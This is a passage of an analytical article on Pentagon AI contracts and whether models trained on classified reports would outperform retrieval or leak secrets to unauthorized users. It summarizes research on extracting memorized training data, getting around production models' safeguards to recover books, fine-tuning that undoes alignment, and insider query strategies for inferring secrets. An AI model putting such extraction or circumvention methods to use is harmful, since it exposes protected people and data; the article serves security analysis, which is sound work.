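There is some reason to doubt the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of P00003. But that paper does not show which text they signed, and both sides say the phrase was removed. They have little reason to lie about something a court could check. Three weeks after the signing, OpenAI also wrote publicly that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national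 security work.

Even if OpenAI's version is true, the document shows that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's model that would rarely refuse its requests, since Evans himself attributes the wording to the Department. The Pentagon put this in writing before its dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis. It apparently accepted OpenAI's objection to a phrase about built-in refusals in the same month that it rejected Anthropic's two bans. The documents give no reason for the difference, but one possibility is that OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses, so the Department no longer faced a contractual ban.

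OpenAI could build a Mission Model without using classified data. Engineers can make a model refuse less often by training it on invented or unclassified requests paired with useful answers, much as Scale AI trained Defense Llama on published doctrine. If OpenAI built such a model, that would therefore not show that the March plan had begun.

### Whether any clause covers training on government data

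None of the contract language that The Intercept has quoted mentions training a model on government data. Three passages come near it.

Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies may receive briefings on military missions "to inform development / release of technologies". A company's staff can therefore use what they learn when deciding what to build next. For example, an engineer who hears that analysts struggle with long intercepts could make the next model better at long documents. The company could do this without training on the briefing itself, although the quoted wording does not forbid such training.

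The companies advise the CDAO on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform, and join military staff in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of these meetings are classified, so company staff were already due to discuss secrets with the Department under the 2025 agreements, though that is a much smaller step than storing secrets in a model's weights.

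The wording in the 2025 agreements that most suggests training is "iterative refinement," which covers intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This is true even of Anthropic's agreement, although the company's terms of use banned lethal autonomous warfare. The agreements do not define autonomous systems, which could include a cargo drone or a program that patches computers. Refining a model normally means changing it, often by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires data, and the quoted passages do not specify whose data would be used.

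The other lead is the amendment of 27 February, which places OpenAI's engineers with combatant commands and the armed services' units under them. An engineer at a headquarters would see where the model fails on real classified files. OpenAI could then improve the model from a general description of those failures, without removing the files from the building or training on them. Anthropic credited this kind of feedback for Claude Gov.

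The companies may have agreed to more than the released papers show. The government withheld the descriptions of tasks added after the first agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their classified agreements, which were still unreleased in September, may include one.

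OpenAI's published terms don't mention training. They make it fairly clear that the Department may use "the AI System" for lawful purposes and that OpenAI runs it. Nothing in the published extracts gives the Department the right to change the weights, so training a military version on classified data would need OpenAI's cooperation and probably a further clause, unless the redacted text already includes one.

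## Whether training beats letting the model look things up

The Department would need the right to change a model's weights only if the changed model did better work than a strong commercial model with a good search system. Public experiments can't show whether it would on secret data, but several from 2025 and 2026 compare training with search, and their results differ for facts and skills.

A fact is something a report states, such as which brigade has a new missile. A skill is something a model can do with new material, such as telling a tank from a truck in a blurred image or writing a summary in an agency's format. Retrieval can supply a fact written this morning, show the user its source, and leave out reports the user isn't allowed to see. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that facts stored in a model's weights are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. But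 retrieval can teach a skill only to the extent that the model can learn it from a few examples in its input.

### Adding new facts

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They collected Wikipedia's accounts of 2024 events, which three older models of about 7 billion weights had not seen in training. Other AI models wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions that required combining several pieces of information. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

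| Percent correct | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Further training on the raw text | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Original model with retrieval | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| Training on questions and answers | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

Training on raw text, the likeliest method for a large archive, added only 4 to 7 percentage points. Retrieval added 38 to 43.

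Much of the gain that makes training look better in the last row may have come from practice with the question format. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same set of articles. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of training can mix up learning facts with learning the patterns of a task.

Another reason for doubt is that they trained small adapters only in the models' attention layers, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. When Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained only the attention layers of a small model in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), it learned about 1 percent of the new facts. If the same holds here, training more of each model on the raw text might have taught it more, and the high scores in the last row come less from knowledge of 2024 than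 they seem to.

A model learns more from a document when it also trains on reworded versions of it. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) taught a 7-billion-weight model the contents of 117 news articles. Training on the originals alone brought modest gains, while adding many rewritten versions of each article brought much larger ones. An agency that wanted a model to know a particular report might therefore have to generate many paraphrases of it, all of them classified.

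Retrieval did almost as well as giving the model the correct article when the software fetched the whole best-matching article, but accuracy fell sharply when it fetched five short extracts instead. Retrieval also often lowered scores on unrelated tests more than training did, probably because the articles it found were irrelevant to those questions. The 117 articles are also easier to search than an agency's archive. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns that if the search finds the wrong passage, the model will quote it accurately anyway.

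### How new facts can cause false answers

Training on new facts can also make a model less accurate on old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it could recall before the training. Accuracy on these rose to 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it could already recall, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so the new facts caused the drop.

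To find out why, they taught the model about made-up places in real countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million made-up places, the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4.

Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which each name has an internal representation, k, a list of numbers. In simplified form:

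push on an old answer = push towards the new answer × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The angle brackets measure how closely the two representations align. "Bergadena" and "Milan" overlap considerably, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. With a random code the push is just as strong, but the code overlaps very little with Milan, so Milan moves less. The formula is idealized, and it predicts which facts will be damaged more but not exactly how much.

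Military files contain many similar names, such as brigades whose numbers differ by one digit, or the T-62 and T-72 tanks. Kaplan and colleagues did not test such files, but their results suggest that teaching a model a new fact about one brigade could cause it to give wrong answers about another.

They also found a remedy, called self-distillation. Engineers keep a copy of the model from before it learns the new facts, and training penalizes the new version for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

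loss = error on the training data + λ × difference from the copy's predictions

λ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Low-rank adapters did not achieve this. While an adapter is attached, the old facts suffer almost as much as in ordinary training.

The more common precaution is to mix familiar material into the new training data, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found this only partly effective.

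Training a model to state facts it does not know can also lead it to give false answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-weight model on 3,468 ordinary conversations, and another on the same conversations without the claims that the original model could not consistently recall. Both copies were then asked for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36 percent of the first copy's claims and 56 percent of the second's.

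That copy was also far more cautious, declining to answer for 252 people instead of 4. The published percentages imply that its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while its supported claims fell by half. The Pentagon has wanted a model that rarely refuses, but an analyst asking about an obscure foreign officer is better off with no answer than with an invented career. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or continued pretraining for adding new knowledge.

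All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The effects may be larger or smaller in those, and better training methods could reduce them. The results are still good reason to test a trained model on what it knew before, as well as on its new material.

### A model tuned on military documents

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe the best public example of a language model tuned on military text. They all work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells the system. They started with gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, and used other language models to turn military documents and websites into 1.6 million training records. They then compared the result with GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, on four private sets of military questions.

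Each model has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. The table gives EdgeRunner's result at each setting. A tie means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Test | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
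| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

That is impressive for a model that runs on a laptop, and would be useful to a unit without a network connection. But several of the ties are weak evidence that the two models are equally good. On the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner's error was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, which still counted as a tie because there were only 142 questions. In its two wins on the largest test, EdgeRunner's error was only about 5 percent lower.

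The comparison also leaves out the Department's real alternative to training, a model that can look things up, because GPT-5 had no documents to search. One sample question asks what a medic should do under an Army publication, ATP 4-25.12, which a model with a search tool could open. EdgeRunner's own product includes document search, but the tests did not measure what that adds. The military results also omit gpt-oss-20b before tuning, so they don't show how much the training improved it.

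FitzGerald and colleagues found that tuning does not have to ruin a model's general abilities. Across six public tests at three settings, one of 18 comparisons showed a significant loss, in school mathematics at the low-effort setting. Those tests would not show whether the model had begun to mix up military units with similar names.

### Ordinary photographs and radar images

Training is more promising for images, though how promising depends on the kind of image. General models have improved quickly on ordinary satellite photographs. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that general models, without extra training, matched or beat models built for satellite images on several tasks. The specialized models remained competitive at locating a described object and at answering questions about very detailed images. *Do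 Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) likewise observes that specialized models become less competitive as general ones improve.

Small models can still gain a lot from training. In *Landsat30-AU* (2025), fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on questions about Australian satellite images from 74 to 87 percent. On one type of question, accuracy rose from 72 to 100 percent because the model had in effect learned the limits of the imagery's resolution. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a 2-billion-weight model on images of remote areas, including missile launch sites. They first trained it on written chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for spotting defensive layouts and avoiding false alarms at civilian sites. It beat larger general models at describing and classifying the scenes. Neither result shows that a leading commercial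 model would gain as much.

The case for training is much stronger for radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses, so a metal vehicle looks nothing like it does in a photograph. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) warns that a model trained only on optical images may mistake a radar shadow for an ordinary one. In *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025), GPT-5 scored 67 on questions about recognizing targets in radar images, Gemini 3 scored 40 and Grok 4 scored 29. All three did worse overall than a model trained on radar.

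*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), by a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory, measured the gap in more detail. It tested 16 image-recognition models on ten radar tasks, most of them identifying vehicles. These models turn images into numbers and do not write answers. The software gave each test image the label of the most similar training image.

| Model | Average accuracy on the ten tasks |
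|---|---|
| Trained on web images, 304 million weights | 30.8% |
| Same size and family, trained on commercial satellite photographs | 25.6% |
| Best model without radar training, 6.7 billion weights | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuned on radar images, 86 million weights | 61.6% |
| Same, with training images from the main test collection added | 79.6% |

Training on radar images helped far more than using a model nearly 80 times the size, while training on commercial satellite photographs did not help. The best radar model identified 97 percent of vehicles when the test images resembled the training images, but only 45 percent when the backgrounds were more cluttered.

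### One vehicle, two questions

Suppose a radar satellite takes an image of a vehicle partly hidden by trees, and an analyst asks an AI model what type it is and which unit now has it. Identifying the type requires skill, while naming the unit requires a fact that may have changed last week.

With retrieval, software can compare the image with a library of labelled radar images and show the model the closest matches. *SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,108 images of nine types of target, mostly military vehicles. The closest match was of the right type 77.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote among the closest five was right 92.4 percent of the time. A language model fine-tuned on the images scored 99.04 percent, and the same model with retrieval scored 99.24 percent. Retrieval helped more with measurements, reducing the average error in estimates of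 a vehicle's weight from 0.53 to 0.43 metric tons.

These scores are probably higher than the system would get on the analyst's image. The pictures came from a controlled collection and showed whole vehicles, and a random split put very similar pictures in both the training and test sets. Ramirez and colleagues did not test an untrained commercial model with retrieval. They did have to fine-tune the software that reads the radar images, so training may be worthwhile even when the final answer depends on a search.

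An earlier experiment by the same group shows that a model with a high score can still have weaknesses. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a model that captioned radar images with about 98 percent accuracy. When they asked it whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, it nearly always repeated a caption instead of answering. Another version, trained only to name vehicles, invented types such as "D-72", apparently by combining the D7 bulldozer and the T-72 tank. Most of that version's errors involved two vehicles whose images came from a different collection and were converted with different software, so it may have learned traces of the file format as well as the shapes of vehicles.

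Suppose the model was trained in March on reports that the vehicle belonged to the 12th Brigade, and the brigade then handed it to the 40th in October. If an analyst asks in December which unit has the vehicle, the trained model may still name the 12th, without giving a date or source. Retrieval can find the report of the transfer, as long as someone has added it to the library and the analyst is allowed to see it.

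The chance of getting both answers right is the chance of identifying the vehicle multiplied by the chance of then naming the right unit. With invented figures:

- Training alone: 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38
- Retrieval alone: 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675
- Training for the image, retrieval for the unit: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Combining training with search works best here because each method handles the part it is suited to. But if the model mistakes a T-62 for a T-72, for example, the search will return genuine reports about the wrong tank, and the analyst will get a wrong answer with convincing sources.

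### Which military tasks need training

| Task | Best choice on current evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that change, such as locations and numbers | Retrieval | Strong for text, though from small models and easy libraries |
| Recognizing objects in radar images | Training, with retrieval as a check | Strong in familiar conditions, weaker in new ones |
| Describing ordinary satellite photographs | A strong general model first, then training where it fails | Mixed |
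| Questions about doctrine | Retrieval, with training where a small model must work offline | Weak, because the EdgeRunner tests did not include retrieval |
| An agency's format and vocabulary | Try instructions and examples first, then light training | Moderate for format, little for vocabulary |
| Warning signs spread over years of reports | Unknown | No direct public test found |

Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model can learn an answer format without learning many new facts. Training only the attention layers gave 95 percent accuracy on the familiar facts in the training data and left other old knowledge almost intact. An agency could use this method to teach a house style from secret examples while limiting what else the model learns, though a low score on new facts would not prove that the model had learned no secrets.

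The last row of the table, which covers judgments such as using sightings of fuel trucks to predict a missile launch, matters most for the Department's argument. A search that returns five old reports may miss a pattern that appears only across hundreds. Training might capture that pattern, but none of these experiments tests whether it does. They mostly measure how well models recall facts or recognize objects, which is much simpler than predicting what a foreign brigade will do.

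So the official's claim, which was limited to certain tasks, is believable, but it gives little support to training one general military model on every kind of secret report.

### What the trial on unclassified images could show

The planned trial on commercial satellite images could show whether extra training on such images still improves a company's newest model and whether it weakens the model's other abilities. To find out whether training works better than retrieval, staff would need to compare the original and trained models, each with and without retrieval.

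The choice of test images could decide the result. If staff set aside a random fifth of the pictures, the same airfield may appear in both training and testing, and the model can do well by recognizing the place. Holding back every image from certain locations, dates and sensors would be a harder and more realistic test. The drop from 97 to 45 percent that Inkawhich reported shows how much results can depend on conditions.

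A small gain on public satellite photographs would not rule out a larger one from training on secret images. Commercial models may already have learned from many public photographs, and Ma and colleagues warn that some may even have seen the test images. The models have probably seen very few secret images, so they could have more to learn from them.

The Department could also learn something about other sensors, without using secret data, by including radar images, which commercial satellite companies sell too.

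But even a well-designed trial on images would reveal almost nothing about training on written intelligence reports, where the evidence for retrieval is strongest and similar names could cause false answers. To test training on text, staff could train the model on public reporting about the war in Ukraine published after its original training ended, then check whether learning about one brigade makes its answers about other brigades less accurate.

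## Whether a model would reveal secrets to the wrong users

Suppose one office runs a spy inside a foreign ministry, and the Department trains a model on that office's reports along with everyone else's. An analyst who covers trade, and who has no need to know about the spy, asks the model which ministry officials understand a change in export rules. The model lists three names and adds that one of them has talked to the Americans before. The spy is now in more danger, even though the analyst did nothing wrong. Aalok Mehta warned in March about this kind of leak, in which an operative's name reaches the wrong office.

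A document library can check an analyst's approvals before opening a file, but a model's weights have no access labels to check. Ordinary training doesn't store what the model learns from one office's reports in a separate set of weights. An administrator can therefore bar an analyst from the whole model, but can't withhold only what the model learned from one report.

A secret could reach the wrong colleague in three ways:

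- Accidental repetition: an ordinary question happens to bring out something from another office's files, as it did for the trade analyst.
- Deliberate extraction: an insider with an account keeps asking until the model produces a secret.
- Inference: a user combines many answers, each harmless alone, and works out something secret.

Agencies often use code names for sources in their reports. This makes a model less likely to repeat a real name, but a source's job, city and travel dates can identify the person just as well.

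### How researchers measure memorization

In the standard test for memorization, researchers take a passage of about 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first half, and check whether it writes the second half word for word. Most tests make the model choose its most probable token at every step, so each passage gets a single try. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found that this understates the risk. In one of their examples, the model failed because it ranked one correct token second. When they let it choose at random among its more probable tokens, as many commercial systems do, it had a 16.2 percent chance of completing the passage, so a user would need about six tries on average.

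A model can give a correct answer without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested a model with 32 billion weights on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages from after the training cutoff. When 10 tokens were missing, the model completed the unseen passages about a quarter as often as the ones it had trained on. When 50 were missing, it almost never completed an unseen passage. The Department's testers would need the same kind of comparison, because a model that names the right port may have inferred it from geography.

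A wrong answer does not prove that a model hasn't learned a secret. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), changing only the last words of a request raised a model's accuracy from 0.2 percent to 81.4 percent on capitals it had learned. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) points to research in which word-for-word recall did not reliably predict whether ordinary questions could bring out the same information. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models can also keep a fact without its original wording. A tester who looks only for copied sentences could therefore miss the leak that worries Mehta, a secret fact in a new sentence.

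### What makes a model memorize

Early experiments showed that large models memorize some of their training data and that bigger models memorize more. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, checked 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that looked memorized and found that more than 600 were exact copies of training text. Some of the copied text, including people's names and phone numbers, came from a single document. They also found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published, so a model can reveal training text even when nobody is attacking it.

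Training ChatGPT to behave as a polite assistant at first hid how much of its training data it could leak. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first tested it for *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), it seemed to leak about 50 times less than any earlier model. They then found a way around its usual behavior and recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200.

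In controlled tests, models were much more likely to reveal secrets that appeared many times in their training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a set of ordinary training examples, each between 1 and 50 times. After fine-tuning, they gave each model the text that came just before a secret and asked it to continue. A Llama model with a billion weights produced 16 percent of the secrets planted 5 times, 64 percent of those planted 10 times, and 95 percent of those planted 20 times. A Gemma 3 model of the same size produced almost none of those planted 10 times, but 62 percent of those planted 50 times.

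The models went through the data three times, so a secret with five copies appeared 15 times in training. Secrets with one copy almost never came out. This suggests a lower risk for a report that exists once, but analysts quote important reports in daily summaries, update them and forward them, so an archive could easily hold 20 versions of the same fact. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* notes that near-copies also cause memorization, so the versions need not be identical. Noor and colleagues trained only adapters, so an adapter's small size does not by itself prevent leaks.

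Repetition explains less of how often a model reveals a name when the records are real. For *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues used 26,306 German hospital summaries to train models to write follow-up plans. People's names appeared in the records the models read but not in the plans they learned to write. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often a model produced it.

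Their results also show that it is hard to measure how much a model has leaked. Given the text before a name, a Llama model with 3 billion weights produced the right name 6 times both before and after fine-tuning. But the number of times it produced any name from the records rose from 945 to 4,803. The original model had not trained on the records, so many of its 945 matches were probably common German names. Fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of such matches for models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

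*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason why repetition predicts so little in such records. The OpenAI team trained models to rewrite emails that ended with an invented four-digit code. When the original email contained the code, the model only had to copy it and often could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. When the team removed the code from the original but kept it in the rewrite, the model had to predict it from the rest of the email, and later recall could become reliable.

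The same difference could matter for the Department's choice of training method. If a training example pairs an intercept with its summary, any name in the summary also appears in the intercept, so the model can learn to copy it. If the example is a question and answer without the source document, the model would have to store the name. Continued pretraining on raw reports would also require this, at least the first time a name appears in a report, but this is an inference because Schwarzschild and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

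They also found that codes the model saw late in training could leak more than codes it saw more often but earlier. The mix of planted codes also affected the results. Codes that appeared twice left a detectable trace when the data also held codes that appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. A test that finds little leakage from one set of planted codes is therefore weak evidence that the model won't leak real secrets.

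### How much a model could hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can store. They trained small models on random strings of tokens. These contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model predicted better than chance was memorization. As they added more strings, each model stored more until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that gives:

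70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits = 31.5 gigabytes

This estimate goes far beyond the experiment, which used random strings rather than reports and whose largest models had about 20 million weights, 3,500 times fewer. The figure is also a lower bound, because training does not always find the best way to store the data. Some other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set-up. At 2 bits per weight, the same model could hold 17.5 gigabytes, and at 0.8 it could hold 7.

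By comparison, suppose the Department trained the model on 15 million pages of reports, or 10 billion tokens. If each token carried an average of 4 bits of information, the reports would contain 5 gigabytes, less than even the lowest estimate of the model's capacity. The model would probably store much less than that. Its original training has already used some of its capacity, and Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps, showing them most of the strings many times. But a name and a city take up fewer than 100 bits, so a limit on total storage does not protect any particular secret.

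The same experiments help explain why fine-tuning on a small set of files is riskier than training on the whole web. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more ordinary text than it could store, it kept less about each passage and learned more general patterns. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per weight. The 15 million pages would provide only one token for every seven weights, so the model would have much less need to compress them into general patterns.

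### Books from commercial models

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used small models. Evidence about the leading companies' models comes mainly from copyright research, which tests whether models can reproduce books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. Most had not memorized most of the books, but the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had memorized a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

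In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models, which have extra safeguards against copying. The table shows how much of the same Harry Potter novel they recovered from each model in its best run.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to get around its safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
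| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to continue |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so their results don't rank the models. Harry Potter was also an unusually successful case, since most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while a secret report might exist in only a few versions. The results do show that a model with safeguards can still hold a long text nearly word for word.

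Later training can also undo those safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other leading models on the novels of Haruki Murakami. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of about 7 percent of each test book, counting any run of at least five matching words. After fine-tuning, the three models reproduced an average of about 49 percent of books by other authors, and in some cases 85 to 90 percent. Three-quarters of the matching text was in runs of only five to nine words, but the longest runs exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on simple machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books restored the models' access to text stored during their original training.

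A model's refusal to discuss a spy is therefore weak evidence that it has not stored the spy's name. If a second office later fine-tuned the same model on its own reports, the name might start to appear in answers. Nobody has published a test of this with intelligence reports, but the new tests after each round of training should also check for leaks.

### An insider with 10,000 questions

If each question has the same small chance p of bringing out a secret, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent questions is:

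P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A short test can miss a secret that an insider could find by asking more questions. If the secret appears in one answer in 10,000, a tester who asks 100 questions has a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and one who asks 1,000 has a 9.5 percent chance. An insider who asks 10,000 has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. It takes about 30,000 questions to reach 95 percent.

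The same formula applies to accidental leaks, because it makes no difference whether one person asks 10,000 questions or 10,000 people ask one each. But only relevant questions count. If one question in 1,000 concerns the spy's ministry, users would have to ask about 10 million questions before the chance of a leak reached 63 percent. A popular system could receive that many, given that about 10,000 people were eligible to use the intelligence agencies' version of GPT-4 in 2024.

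An insider would also have to recognize the secret among thousands of wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone can check a phone number or a credit card number elsewhere. A spy's name is much harder to check, and the model may also invent names. A false name could still do harm if a foreign government believed it.

This method misses many memorized passages because the model is too unlikely to produce them. In the 2026 experiments, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 percent of the book consisted of passages that 100,000 tries would almost certainly produce word for word. Some of the other memorized passages would take longer than the age of the universe to produce, even at a thousand tries a second.

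### Combining harmless answers

A user could infer a secret even if the model never repeated a memorized sentence. Suppose 4,000 people work in the ministry and a user wants to know which of them is the spy. The user asks whether American reporting on the ministry is better on trade or on defense, whether it improved after a certain reshuffle, and whether it stops in August, when some of the staff are on vacation. If each answer rules out half of the remaining people, 12 answers are enough, because 2¹² is 4,096. Real answers would not divide the staff so evenly, and some would be wrong. But a filter that looks for secret names would not block these answers, because they don't contain any.

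A skilled analyst could do the same with a good document library, but a model trained on everyone's files makes it easier because it can answer from reports the analyst could never open.

There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. The closest evidence comes from research on the narrower question of whether an outsider can tell that a particular text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues found that detecting a text is always easier than getting the model to reproduce it. In some cases, their method scored 0.97, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, even though the model could not reproduce a single passage exactly. An insider who already had a copy of a foreign official's message might use such a method to learn whether American intelligence had intercepted it.

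This method uses the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. It also stops working on the average passage once the training data greatly exceeds the model's capacity. The Department's files might not be large enough for that to happen, if the calculation for 15 million pages is roughly right.

### Cleared users and logged questions

The people in these experiments could ask whatever they liked. On a classified network, users have clearances, the system would normally record their questions, and anyone caught searching for another office's secrets could lose their career or go to prison. Asking 10,000 questions at one a minute would take 167 hours, about a month of full working days. A script could ask them faster, but it would stand out more in the logs.

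None of the experiments measured how much these controls help. They probably help a good deal against deliberate extraction, though people with clearances can still leak secrets. Chelsea Manning had a Top Secret clearance when she gave WikiLeaks the diplomatic cables. The controls help less against inference, because a dozen sensible questions about a ministry look like an analyst's normal work. Logs can't prevent an accidental leak, because the user has already read the answer by the time anyone reviews them. The reviewer may not notice the leak either, unless he or she is cleared to know who the spy is.

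The laboratory tests may also overstate the danger, because researchers usually gave the model the exact words that came before the secret, which the trade analyst would not have. But the researchers knew which secrets they had planted, while the Department would have to look for leaks among millions of real ones. Statistical warning signs would not help it much. Noor and colleagues tested three scores used to detect memorization, and the best was only moderately good at predicting which secrets would come out.

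The Department therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how often its own model would leak secrets. The experiments used either small models trained on private records or large models trained on famous books, while the March plan would train large models on secret reports. For a fair estimate, the Department would need to plant secrets in the actual training data and test whether the model reveals them under the restrictions that real users face.

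### Leaks to the outside world

Mehta's view that a properly built system would rarely leak to the outside world is reasonable, because the weights are a single large file in a guarded building. Users never need direct access to that file, so the Department can restrict access to a few administrators. It can also watch for anyone trying to move roughly 140 gigabytes of data. Controlling what thousands of users learn from the model's answers is much harder.

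Theft of the model's weights would do far more damage than one bad answer. Anyone who had the weights could question the model for years with no logs or limits, and could fine-tune it to weaken its refusals. They could also read the probability the model gives to each name on a list of suspects, without waiting for it to produce a name. A foreign intelligence service might learn a lot from a secret that no user would have seen in an answer.

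Authorized transfers create a similar risk. In June, for example, President Trump ordered the sharing of models between secure networks. Each copy of a model trained on secrets would be another file to guard, possibly under different rules.

Users could also leak the model's answers outside the Department, as people can already do with the contents of a secret document. Until now, a disloyal employee could usually take only what they had permission to open or could persuade a colleague to share. If a shared model revealed another office's secrets to that employee, the employee could leak those too. Mehta's confidence about outside leaks therefore depends partly on preventing the internal leaks that worry him more.

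## Whether secrets can be walled off or removed from a model

Companies have a milder version of the Department's problem. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn that a model fine-tuned on a company's internal data can leak it to employees not authorized to see it. Engineers have proposed several remedies, which differ most in whether a user's question is ever processed by weights trained on another office's secrets.

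### A separate model for each group

The surest remedy is to follow the strict access rule described earlier and give each group of users a model trained only on files that everyone in the group may open. Training just three models, one each for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, would be cheap but wouldn't account for compartments.

An agency with ten compartments has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of access, because a person either has approval for each compartment or doesn't. With 20 compartments there are more than a million. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) calls a model for every combination "obviously impractical".

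With ten compartments, computing alone might not rule out training a separate model for each of the 1,024 combinations. If each compartment held 1 billion tokens of reports, the training sets would total 5.12 trillion tokens, because each compartment appears in half of the combinations. Training a 70-billion-weight model on each set would take 1,000 chips about 62 days, and the finished models would fill 143 terabytes. Testing would be much harder, since staff would have 1,024 models to examine. If the company released a new model every month, two would have come out before the training finished.

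In practice an agency would need far fewer models, because most combinations of approvals have no users. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) make this point about organizations in general in *Permissioned LLMs*, a study mainly from Oracle. If an agency's staff hold only 40 different combinations, it needs 40 models. But someone who gains or loses an approval may need a model that nobody has trained yet.

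### An adapter for each compartment

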